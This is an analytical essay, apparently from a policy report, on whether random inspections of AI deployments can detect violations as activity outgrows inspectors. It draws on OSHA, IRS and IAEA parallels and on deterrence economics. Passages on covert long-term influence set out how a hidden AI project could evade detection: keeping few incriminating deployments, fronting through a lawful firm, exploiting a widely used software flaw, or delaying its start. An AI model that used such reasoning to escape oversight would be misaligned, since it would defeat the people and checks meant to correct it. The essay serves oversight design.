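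*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors can check random chips for traces of a prohibited training run. Finding traces on one chip is enough to expose the whole run. For a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to check 771 chips a year if the owner has 100,000 chips, but about 77,000 if it has 10 million. The sample has to grow because the run uses the same number of chips in both cases, so its share of the larger stock is a hundred times smaller. The paper also estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could cover a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

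Such a small number of inspectors is enough because a large training run leaves evidence on many chips at once. An operator that repeats a violation across its deployments also leaves evidence in many places. If p is the chance of detecting the violation in any one deployment and the inspections are independent, the chance of catching the operator at least once across v violating deployments is 1 − (1 − p)^v. At a p of 3%, this is 26% for ten deployments and 95% for a hundred. Even with a low p, an operator is therefore much more likely to be caught for a widespread violation than for an isolated one, as long as the inspectorate can trace the violation back to it.

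For the programme as a whole, solving the formula for n gives the number of inspections needed to reach a chosen chance C of at least one find:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f × q)

The first three rows below are Bodkin and colleagues' figures for their comprehension audits. The last two apply the same calculation to rarer failures.

| Share of units that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
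|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The table counts only units that would fail an audit, which sets q at 1. If inspectors find 60% of violations, the last figure rises from 4,603 to about 7,700. Bodkin and colleagues also assume that failures are independent and that auditors choose units at random rather than by risk. They mainly want to detect a systematic loss of understanding, so it is reasonable for them to look for a high failure rate. A handful of deliberate violations would produce a failure rate closer to the one in the bottom row, or lower.

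Veterinary authorities face the same problem when they try to show that a country is free of a cattle disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that authorities choose a "design prevalence", a low level that the infection would reach or exceed if it were present. They then calculate the probability that their tests would miss an infection at that level. They usually assume there are no false positives, because someone investigates every positive result until it is confirmed or dismissed.

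False alarms would add to AI inspectors' follow-up work. The cheaper audit of agent records flagged 5.9% of safe runs as unsafe. At that rate, 3,000 inspections would produce about 177 false alarms alongside the two or so real finds.

### What a clean sample allows one to conclude

If 3,000 inspections find nothing, violations may still exist. The largest violation rate r that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce such a sample 5% of the time. If inspectors never miss a violation, then

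(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, r is close to 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. After 3,000 clean inspections, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of deployments, or 60 of the 60,000, contain a violation.

Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they followed and for how long. The rule accounts only for the number of patients. For inspections, q measures thoroughness, so the limit becomes 3 / (n × q). With q at 0.6, the rate after a clean year could still be as high as 0.17%, or 100 deployments.

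For violations that no inspection would reveal, q is zero and there is no limit. So 3,000 clean inspections of 50 hours each provide no evidence about violations that take 60 hours to uncover.

### Sampling in proportion to size

So far every deployment has had the same chance of selection, whether it completes ten runs a year or a million. Financial auditors often give larger items a larger chance. *Annex 1 to Guideline No.3*, which sets out how to audit EU farm payments, recommends monetary unit sampling. Each euro has the same chance of selection, and auditors examine any payment that contains a selected euro, so a payment of €10,000 is a hundred times as likely to be examined as one of €100. In the guideline's example, auditors can judge whether errors exceed 2% of spending from a sample of between 59 and 181 payments, however many payments there are. The sample size depends on how far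 they trust the paying agency's own controls.

Audit rules of the European Union allow both equal-chance selection and selection by size. For AI deployments, the number of runs could take the place of euros. The chance of inspecting a given deployment would then be

audit rate for the deployment = n × (its runs / all runs)

as long as the result is no more than 1. The average deployment in the example completes 1,000 runs a year and keeps its 5% audit rate. A deployment with 10,000 runs would have a 50% chance of inspection, and one with 100 runs would have a 0.5% chance.

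Whether this makes detection in the large deployment ten times as likely depends on how the violation is spread. If it affects a fixed share of all runs, inspectors can find it as easily in a large deployment as in a small one, and p rises to 30%. If it occurs in a single run, inspectors have ten times the area to search, in Koopman's terms, with the same effort, so q falls to about 9% and p is only 4.3%. With equal-chance selection, p for that single run would have been 0.4%.

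Selection by size also removes an operator's incentive to merge deployments, because the operator can expect the same number of inspections however it divides its activity. But inspectors almost never examine small deployments, and the number of runs is a poor measure of how much harm a deployment could do. An inspectorate could instead weight its selection by money handled or by access to critical systems, if it trusts those figures.

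### When one flaw fools every inspector

Most of these formulas treat inspections as independent trials, so a miss in one doesn't change the probability of a miss in the next. *The Theory of Search. II. Target Detection* (Koopman, 1956) ties its methods to visual search, where successive glimpses are essentially independent. A lookout who misses a ship may well see it a minute later. But an inspector who doesn't understand how a falsified log works will probably not understand it on a second reading, and a colleague with the same training may be no better.

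A find probability of 60% can describe two different situations. Each inspector might have an independent 60% chance of spotting any violation. Or there might be a 60% chance that every inspector sees through a given method of concealment and a 40% chance that it fools them all. The results differ once the same method appears in more than one place.

| What inspectors might catch | Misses are independent | All inspectors share the same blind spot |
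|---|---|---|
| A violation in one deployment | 3% | 3% |
| The same violation in at least one of an operator's 100 deployments | 95% | 60% |
| At least one of 60 violations that use the same method | 83% | 57% |

More inspections cannot raise the second column above 60%. With a shared blind spot, the 3% in the first row is an average of 5% for violators whose method inspectors recognise and zero for the rest. This difference matters for deterrence because an operator or AI system that knows which group it belongs to will not respond to the average.

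Similar violations in similar places cause a separate problem. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* explains that animals from the same herd resemble each other, so testing 30 from one herd reveals less about a country than testing 30 from different herds. To allow for this, researchers multiply the required sample by a design effect,

D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

where b is the number of animals tested per herd and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for identical. Suppose inspectors save on travel by visiting 100 firms and examining 30 deployments at each. If ρ is 0.2, D is 6.8, and the 3,000 inspections provide about as much information as 441 independent ones. By the rule of three, a clean result would then rule out only violation rates above about 0.7%, instead of 0.1%, even if inspectors never missed anything.

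For non-communicable diseases, ρ is typically between 0 and 0.05. It could be much higher for AI, because thousands of deployments may run copies of the same model and share its faults. An inspectorate would have to spread its sample across models as well as firms, because sampling many firms would not solve this problem if they all used the same model.

Inspectors who rely on AI tools may bring the same problem into the inspection. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits by the auditor's independence. It considers a company that has one AI agent check purchase orders and invoices and a second agent from the same model family repeat the checks. It gives this arrangement the lowest grade, the same as letting the first agent audit itself, even though a separate audit team is in charge. The grade is based on the paper's analysis, and nobody measured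 how often such a pair of agents makes the same mistake. But if 100 human inspectors all use one AI tool to decide which logs to read, they will all miss any record the tool overlooks.

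## What happens when activity outgrows the inspectors

The 3% detection probability in the running example applies to one year, in which 100 inspectors cover 60,000 deployments. If the same inspectors face 120,000 deployments a year later, the formula gives 1.5%, even though each inspection is as good as before. To project further ahead, let the number of deployments grow at a rate g and inspection capacity at a rate c. If depth and find probability stay the same, then after t years

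p(t) = p(0) × exp(−(g − c)t)

The rates are continuous, so activity that doubles every year has a g of ln 2, or about 0.69. Only the growth gap g − c matters, so activity that doubles while staff stays fixed has the same effect on p as activity that quadruples while staff doubles.

| Growth gap (g − c) | Yearly growth in deployments per inspector | p after 5 years | p after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
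| 0.05 | 5% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.20 | 22% | 1.1% | 0.41% |
| 0.40 | 49% | 0.41% | 0.055% |
| 0.69 | 100% | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| 0.92 | 150% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

If the number of deployments doubled every year, it would reach 1.92 million after five years. The inspector time available for each would fall from 2.5 hours to less than five minutes, and p would fall from 3% to about 0.09%. Keeping p at 3% would take 3,200 inspectors by then and more than 100,000 after ten years. Shorter inspections would not help, because the best length of an inspection doesn't depend on the number of deployments.

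In the bottom row, deployments grow as fast as sales of AI computing power, about 2.5-fold a year, with no new inspectors. If the inspectorate grew by 40% a year, as the EU AI Office's total staff recently did, p would be 0.17% after five years instead of 0.03%, still only about a twentieth of its starting value. With a gap of 0.05, p takes 14 years to halve, so the inspectorate has time to notice and respond.

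### Whether violations grow with activity

The projection tracks the chance that inspectors catch a given violating deployment. Their chance of finding at least one violation falls only if violations grow more slowly than deployments per inspector. The table compares two cases after deployments have doubled every year for five years while the number of inspectors stayed fixed. In the first case, violating deployments remain 0.1% of the total, and in the second, their number remains 60.

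| | Today | After 5 years, violations stay at 0.1% | After 5 years, violations stay at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 60,000 | 1,920,000 | 1,920,000 |
| Violating deployments | 60 | 1,920 | 60 |
| Detection probability for each | 3% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Expected finds in a year | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| Chance of at least one find in a year | 83% | 83% | 5.5% |

If the share of activity that breaks the rules stays constant, the inspectorate still finds about two violations a year, but the number it misses rises from 58 to about 1,918. Someone who looked only at the violations it found might think nothing had changed. If each violation does as much harm as before, the total harm from missed violations is about 33 times as large.

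If the number of violations stays constant as activity grows, the amount of harm stays the same, but inspectors detect less and less of it. Years in which they find no violations, which used to be fairly unusual, become normal. This is the worse case if a few violations could do great damage.

The actual outcome could fall anywhere in between. The expected number of finds is the number of violations multiplied by p, so if violations grow at a rate v, finds grow at v − (g − c). In the example, if violations grew by 50% a year, there would be about 456 after five years, and the chance of finding at least one in a year would be 35%.

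### Which case fits long-term covert influence

Suppose the violating deployments all belong to one hidden project, and finding any one of them exposes the whole project. A project that stays at 0.1% of deployments then faces an 83% risk of exposure every year, however large the economy becomes, and has less than a 3% chance of lasting two years. A project that stays at 60 deployments faces the same 83% risk in the first year, but its annual risk drops to 59% a year later and to 5.5% after five years.

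Christiano's scenario of AI systems quietly gaining influence seems to resemble the constant-share case. Influence is relative, so a project must grow as fast as the economy to keep control of 0.1% of it. A project that did not grow would become harder to find but also less important.

However, under equal-chance sampling, the risk of detection depends on how many deployments contain evidence, not on how much influence the project has. The project could run the same 60 deployments on an ever larger scale. It could also do most of its business openly, for example through a law-abiding trading firm, and hide only the fact that an AI system controls the firm. A concealed flaw in software that many other systems rely on might give it growing influence from a single place. In all these cases, the project's influence grows as fast as the economy, while the number of deployments that could reveal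 the project stays about the same. Sampling deployments in proportion to their size would counter the first method but not the other two.

Inspectors who uncover one part of a project may also miss the rest. If the parts have no visible connection, inspectors might treat the one they found as an isolated fraud and close the case. The risk stays constant in the favourable case only if they can follow the links between parts.

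The assumption of a constant share fits unplanned misconduct better. If a flaw in training leads a model to falsify results in one deployment out of a thousand, the number of falsifying deployments rises with use of the model. Finding one would also reveal something about every copy. But a planner trying to avoid inspectors would choose whichever arrangement leaves the fewest traces. An inspectorate worried mainly about deliberate, long-term influence should therefore probably assume a roughly constant number of incriminating deployments and treat the constant share as the optimistic case.

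### The lifetime chance of discovery

A persistent violation gives inspectors a new chance every year, which should count in their favour. To see how much, divide the future into very short periods of length dt. The chance of escaping detection in one period is 1 − p(t) × dt, and the chance of escaping in all of them is the product of these terms. As the periods become shorter, the product approaches exp(−S), where S is the sum of p(t) × dt over the whole future. For a p that declines exponentially, this sum is finite:

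S = p(0) / (g − c)

so the probability that inspectors ever find the violation is

lifetime chance of discovery = 1 − exp(−p(0) / (g − c))

as long as g is greater than c. With p(0) at 3% and yearly doubling, it is about 4%. A violator in a single deployment therefore has a 96% chance of never being caught, even if it continues forever.

| Growth gap (g − c) | Chance of discovery within 10 years | Lifetime chance of discovery |
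|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 45% |
| 0.10 | 17% | 26% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 14% |
| 0.69 | 4% | 4% |

If activity doubles every year, half of a violator's lifetime risk of discovery falls in the first year and three-quarters in the first two. A violator that has not been caught by then is almost safe. Giving it an even chance of eventual discovery would require a starting p of about 48%, or 1,600 inspectors instead of 100.

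The starting date matters just as much. A project of 60 linked deployments that begins today has a 93% lifetime chance of exposure, because it runs through the early years when inspections are fairly common. Starting the same project five years later reduces that chance to 8%. Anyone planning a violation therefore has a reason to wait, and an inspection programme may look effective in its first years partly because violators are waiting.

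If capacity keeps pace with activity, p stays at 3% and S grows without limit, so discovery becomes certain in the long run. But the chance of discovering a violation in one deployment takes 23 years to reach 50% and 77 years to reach 90%.

Discovery also becomes certain if staff numbers are fixed and activity grows only linearly, by the same number of deployments each year. If activity increases each year by a fraction r of its original level, then

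chance of escaping for t years = (1 + r × t)^(−p(0) / r)

which falls towards zero as t increases. But it can fall so slowly that the certainty means nothing in practice. If the number of deployments rises by 60,000 a year, the chance of discovery is 7% after ten years and 13% after a hundred, and an even chance takes about 11 billion years. If it rises by only 3,000 a year, an even chance takes about 43 years. The rate of growth over the next few decades matters much more than whether the curve is eventually linear or exponential.

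These results assume that inspections happen continuously. If the inspectorate drew its whole sample at the start of each year, before that year's growth, the lifetime chance of detection under yearly doubling would be 5.9% instead of 4.2%. The results also assume independent draws. If all inspectors share a blind spot for 40% of violations, the lifetime chance can never exceed 60%, even when capacity keeps pace with growth. A shared blind spot hardly affects the 4.2% figure, because few violators are inspected twice under yearly doubling.

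Finally, the formula applies only if growth never stops. If activity doubled for five years and then levelled off, p would stay near 0.09% and inspectors would eventually find every recognisable violation, but it would take about 700 years for a given violation to have an even chance of being found.

### Workplace safety inspectors

Older inspectorates have also fallen behind their workloads, though none of those below faced a workload that came close to doubling every year. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, has lost ground recently mainly because its staff shrank. The agency counted 892 federal inspectors at the end of fiscal 2022, 878 a year later, 812 in 2024 and 629 in September 2025 (Esola, *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*, 2026). The Labor Department's inspector general,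 who counts them differently, found a smaller fall, from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0*, 2026).

The drop from 812 to 629 inspectors in one year amounts to a growth gap of 0.26 even if the number of workplaces did not change. In the projection formula, this has the same effect as a 29% increase in activity. Inspections also fell 20% over six months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to data released by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

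The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, counts 1,651 inspectors, including those employed by the states, for 12 million workplaces, or one for about 7,300. Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows* reports the AFL-CIO's estimate that federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit every workplace under its jurisdiction once. That is an audit rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in the running example. There are now 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers, the fewest in at least 45 years, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

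OSHA has responded partly by asking employers to do more themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* describes a programme that exempts companies from inspections after an on-site evaluation, and a new one that helps employers develop safety programmes. Nevada requires some employers to analyse the hazards of each job. Exemptions free inspectors for other workplaces, but exempt companies no longer face the threat of a random inspection, so the approach depends on the evaluation remaining accurate.

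The consequences so far are hard to judge. Mehta (2026), in *Workplace safety news*, reports that the recorded rate of nonfatal injuries in private industry fell to a 20-year low of 2.3 per 100 workers in 2024. That was before most of the staff losses, and the AFL-CIO believes that many injuries go unreported. Still, the figure suggests that workplaces can become safer even when inspections are very rare. But the victims of a hidden AI violation, unlike injured workers, may not know that they have been harmed.

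### Tax audits

Over the past decade, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has received more tax returns while its resources for audits have shrunk, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. It closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025. That year it processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026). Even if every audit had been of an individual, the IRS would have audited only about 0.3% as many returns as it processed.

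The number of closed audits fell by less than 2% from 505,514 a year earlier (IRS, 2025). But CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reported that the agency lost about 36% of its examination staff and that revenue from audits dropped from $10.0 billion to $6.5 billion. Closed audits lag behind these declines because many of them began before the staff left. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the IRS started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal 2025, down from 387,000 the year before. These rounded counts imply a 21% fall, although the Treasury's watchdog puts it at 30%.

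The IRS learns its final audit rates even later, because it can keep opening audits of a year's returns until the legal time limit expires. The latest year past that limit is 2021, for which the IRS had audited 6.6% of individuals with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million. A four-year delay matters little when the number of returns and other forms grows by about 2% a year, as it did in fiscal 2025. If AI activity doubled every year, an inspectorate with the same delay would learn its audit rate for a given year when activity was already 16 times as large.

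These rates show that one of the agency's main adaptations is to concentrate audits where the most money is at stake. Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026) finds the same pattern among companies, where relatively few audits produced a disproportionate share of the additional tax that auditors recommended. Despite this focus, the number of new audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell from about 58,000 to 43,000.

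The IRS uses computers to compare tax returns with reports from employers and other third parties, and contacts people when the two disagree. It closed 987,460 such cases in fiscal 2025, and another 592,773 in which it used third-party reports to assess tax on people who had filed no return. It also sent about 3.2 million notices to people who had not filed, up from none in fiscal 2023, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Part of that increase came from restarting notices paused during the pandemic.

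The two matching programmes handled more than three times as many cases as the auditors. They brought in about $5,600 per case, while audits led to recommendations of about $54,000 each. Matching works well for catching large numbers of simple discrepancies, but only in income that somebody else reports. It therefore makes up for some of the lost audits but adds no protection for the rest of the tax system.

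### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to make sure that states do not secretly divert material to weapons. Such diversion is the closest parallel to a violation that stays the same size while the economy grows. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* describes the aim as timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

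This threshold does not rise when the nuclear industry grows, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not depend on how many reactors exist. At the end of 2023, one significant quantity was about 1/236,000 of the material under safeguards, and that fraction shrinks as the industry expands.

The fixed threshold is a particular problem in plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, as liquid or powder, because inspectors there cannot count items. They compare the amount they measure with the amount that should be present according to the plant's records. The two amounts rarely match exactly because every measurement has some error, and the error usually grows with the amount the plant handles.

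Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the measured balance has a standard error of 1%. That is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting a diversion and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard errors:

smallest reliably detectable diversion = 3.3 × 1% × 8,000 kg = 264 kg

This is enough for 33 weapons by the IAEA's measure. In a plant that handled 80 kilograms a year with the same percentage error, the figure would be 2.6 kilograms, well below one significant quantity. The large plant would need a standard error of about 0.03% to bring its figure down to one significant quantity.

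Balancing the plant's accounts every month helps inspectors detect sudden diversions. The plant handles 667 kilograms in a month, so inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 22 kilograms. That is still nearly three significant quantities, and someone who took a few kilograms a month could stay below the detection limit for much longer. If an instrument always errs in the same direction, adding up the monthly results does not remove the error.

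This difficulty dates back to at least 1980, when GAO, the US congressional watchdog, warned that diversions of significant quantities of plutonium might escape detection in large operating plants. Nobody could then measure the plutonium in spent fuel directly, and calculated estimates were uncertain by about 10% on average. Instruments have since improved, but the argument about scale remains. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that countries should not run large commercial plants of this kind without highly credible assurances against diversion.

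Inspectors of AI would have the same problem if they looked for diverted computing power by checking totals. With a metering error of 1%, unauthorised use of 1,000 chips would stand out in a stock of 10,000, where the error is 100 chips, but not in a stock of 10 million, where the error is 100,000. Growth would then reduce the find probability, q, as well as the audit rate, so the projection formula, which holds q fixed, would be too optimistic.

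### How the IAEA's workload and budget have moved

The IAEA publishes unusually clear figures on both its workload and its effort. The table combines its summaries for 2021, 2022 and 2023.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant quantities under safeguards | 226,116 | 230,754 | 235,939 |
| Facilities and other locations | 1,334 | 1,353 | 1,367 |
| Days in the field | 14,649 | 14,066 | 14,302 |
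| Facilities sending data remotely | 148 | 159 | 165 |

Material grew by about 2% a year and the number of locations by about 1%, while field days fell slightly, so field days per significant quantity dropped by about 6% in two years. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because the period is short and the pandemic disrupted inspections in 2021. The number of visits has not risen since. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 2025, compared with 3,136 in 2023.

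The budget gives a stronger reason to expect a widening gap. According to the IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the regular budget for nuclear verification is €171.4 million in both 2025 and 2026, and the same amount is planned for 2027. The agency estimated that its costs would rise by 3.8% a year, but member states agreed to no increase. If that estimate is right and material keeps growing by 2% a year, the budget's purchasing power per significant quantity will fall by about 11% between 2025 and 2027. The growth gap is then about 0.06 a year, close to the mildest case in the projection table.

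Member states don't always pay on time either. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which owe 45% of the budget between them, have increasingly paid late. In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. The article traces the budget pressure to the 1980s, when the main Western contributors began to insist on zero real growth across the United Nations system, and later on budgets that did not even rise with inflation. Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap, and in 2023 they added €28 million to a regular safeguards budget of €162 million.

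The IAEA has adapted by concentrating on the most important routes to a weapon. The agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how its staff identify the paths by which each state could acquire weapons material and estimate how long each would take. Staff check short paths and those involving the most sensitive material more often and more intensively. In almost all the states where the agency has applied its revised procedure, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency also relies on better randomisation, so that fewer visits still leave operators unsure when the next one will come.

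Equipment does more of the routine work. More facilities send data remotely, and the agency bought more than 2,800 satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023. Deep-learning software now reviews surveillance images from seven facilities in Canada, which substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on the images. A partly autonomous robot can check spent fuel in storage ponds. The agency also works with designers of new reactors to make them easier to inspect.

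These are sensible changes, and the agency still drew conclusions for 175 of 190 states in 2024, according to the IAEA. The other 15 had agreements too limited to support one, which is a legal problem rather than a shortage of inspectors. But a one-off improvement only postpones the decline. If a reform makes inspectors m times as productive, it buys

delay = ln(m) / (g − c)

years before p returns to its old level. With the IAEA's gap of about 0.06, doubling productivity buys roughly 12 years. With activity doubling every year, it buys one. The agency began revising its state-level procedure in 2019 and finished in 2024, and in those five years yearly doubling would have multiplied its workload by 32.

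## Testing whether the penalty still deters

Whether a low detection probability still deters violations depends on how the penalty compares with the gain. Let B be what a violator gains if inspectors do not catch it, and L what it loses if they do. Suppose also that the inspectorate announces its inspection rate and keeps to it, although real inspectors may not. A violation then doesn't pay as long as

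p × L ≥ (1 − p) × B

The left side is the expected loss and the right side is the expected gain, so the *penalty ratio*, L/B, must be at least (1 − p) / p. In the running example, p is 3% and the minimum ratio is about 32. A hidden practice that earns a firm $1 million must therefore cost it about $32 million if inspectors find it. After activity has doubled every year for five years, p is 0.09% and the minimum ratio is about 1,070, so the same practice must cost more than $1 billion.

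The condition comes from Gary Becker's model of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, gives the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the fine and U measures how much the offender values a sum of money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − p × f. Becker's offender keeps the proceeds and pays the fine out of them, so L is the fine minus the gain. The fine itself must then be at least B / p, or 33 times the gain when p is 3%.

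The model in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, instead makes a violator forfeit the gain and pay the fine as well. L is then simply the fine, and their result gives the *break-even detection probability* directly:

break-even p = B / (B + L)

Violating is more profitable than complying whenever p is below this value. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider people who don't calculate but copy whoever seems to be doing better. The threshold is the same for them, because it determines whether violators or compliers do better. But if p fell below it, violations would spread gradually, as people noticed that others were getting away with them.

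### The break-even date

When activity outgrows the inspectors, p falls until it reaches the break-even value. Combining the projection formula with the deterrence condition gives the number of years this takes:

t = ln(p(0) × (1 + L/B)) / (g − c)

If the penalty ratio cannot exceed 100, the break-even probability is about 1%. If activity also doubles every year, p falls below that level in about 1.6 years. By then, the inspectors in the running example would have found about three violations, too few to show whether the programme was working.

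| Penalty ratio (L/B) | Break-even p | Years until break-even, growth gap 0.05 | Growth gap 0.20 | Growth gap 0.69 (yearly doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | already past | already past | already past |
| 50 | 2.0% | 8.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 22 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 68 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 114 | 29 | 8.2 |

A tenfold increase in the penalty postpones the date by ln(10) / (g − c). That is 46 years if g − c is 0.05, but only 3.3 years if activity doubles every year. The penalty would then also have to double every year to keep deterring indefinitely.

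Each operator has its own break-even date. Operators with much to gain and little to lose reach theirs first, so deterrence would probably weaken gradually across the economy. As more operators pass their dates, more have a reason to violate, so a projection that holds violations at 0.1% of deployments would be too optimistic.

In theory, the inspectorate could offset a falling p by raising penalties. Becker gives a reason to prefer this policy, which is that catching offenders uses police and court time, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders care only about average outcomes, the cheapest way to deter them is to catch very few and impose enormous fines on those who are caught.

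Becker shows that halving the probability of conviction and doubling the fine makes an offence more attractive to people who enjoy risk. He cites two studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of punishment, and infers that offenders tend to like risk. If operators resemble those offenders, the penalty ratios in the table are too low.

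### Why penalties have ceilings

A violator cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, a power company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In Shavell's model, parties that must pay for any harm they cause take no care if their assets are low enough. The problem is milder when a party can avoid liability by taking proper care, as it could by complying in an inspection programme.

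Suppose an AI operator has $50 million in assets and could gain $1 million from a violation. Its penalty ratio is then at most 50, and with yearly doubling the operator reaches break-even in about seven months. If it could gain $10 million, its ratio would be at most 5 and its break-even probability about 17%, so a p of 3% would not deter it even today. Limited assets therefore weaken deterrence most for the most profitable violations. An owner can also deliberately lower the maximum ratio by running risky deployments through a subsidiary with little money.

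Governments can require operators to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules may improve decisions about risky activities but may also shut out some parties with few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, because they can charge careless ones more. In the unmeasured region, an insurer would see the same reported results as everyone else, so it would probably need its own inspectors.

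Very high penalties for small violations also remove the reason to avoid large ones. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Suppose a court imposes its maximum penalty of $100 million on an AI operator for either a $1 million violation or a $10 million one. An operator already committing the smaller violation then risks no further penalty by adding the larger one. Scaling the penalties to the gains would reduce the penalty for the smaller violation to $10 million. Both violations would then have a penalty-to-gain ratio of 10 and a break-even probability of 9%, so a p of 3% would deter neither.

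Inspectors will sometimes penalise innocent operators, which also limits how harsh a penalty can be. Suppose one in every 1,000 inspections of compliant deployments wrongly ends in a penalty. The 3,000 inspections would then produce about three wrongful penalties a year, compared with 1.8 correct ones. If the programme deterred most violations, an even larger share of penalties would fall on innocent operators. After five years of doubling, there would still be about three wrongful penalties a year, but each would have to be 33 times as large to maintain deterrence.

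Stigler counts lost confidence in enforcement among the costs of convicting innocent people, and adds that such convictions weaken deterrence because obeying the law no longer guarantees safety. If w is the yearly chance that a compliant operator suffers a wrongful penalty, the deterrence condition becomes

(p − w) × L ≥ (1 − p) × B

In this example w is only 0.005%, so it barely affects incentives. Courts and the public would probably refuse to ruin three innocent firms every year, well before wrongful findings weakened deterrence much.

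### What an operator can lose

An operator that knowingly commits a violation can weigh fines and liability much as Becker describes. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models an operator that must remove people's data from a trained AI model on request. Thorough removal makes the model perform worse, so the operator is tempted to do it poorly. The auditor runs statistical tests and treats a single failure as a violation. The operator must then pay a fine and remove the data properly.

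In this model, the auditor may be able to inspect less as deletion requests increase. More requests make thorough removal more costly, so the operator removes less and the violation becomes easier to detect. Something similar could help an overstretched inspectorate, since violators who feel safe may hide less carefully, which would raise the find probability, q. But q cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 60% to 100% would increase p by two-thirds, and yearly doubling would cancel out that gain in about nine months.

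A fine works less directly when an AI system commits a violation without the operator's knowledge. The fine gives the operator a reason to supervise the system more closely, but supervision helps only if the operator can find what inspectors would find. If finding a violation takes a 50-hour forensic examination, the operator must pay for such examinations or risk the fine. A large enough fine might make the examinations worth paying for, and they would then add to the public inspections. If the operator cannot detect the violation at any reasonable price, it can only stop using the system or treat the fine as a business expense.

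### What an AI system can lose

For an AI system, a penalty might mean retraining, withdrawal from use or the loss of particular jobs and tools. Agarwal and colleagues treat retraining as the penalty and express the resulting incentive as a deterrence margin:

margin = audit probability × (reward for good conduct − reward when caught) − gain from misconduct

Training makes good conduct more likely when the margin is positive and less likely when it is negative. This is Becker's condition, with the drop in reward in place of the fine. The condition applies only if inspection results are used in training. Fining the operator does not change the model's behaviour unless someone retrains the model.

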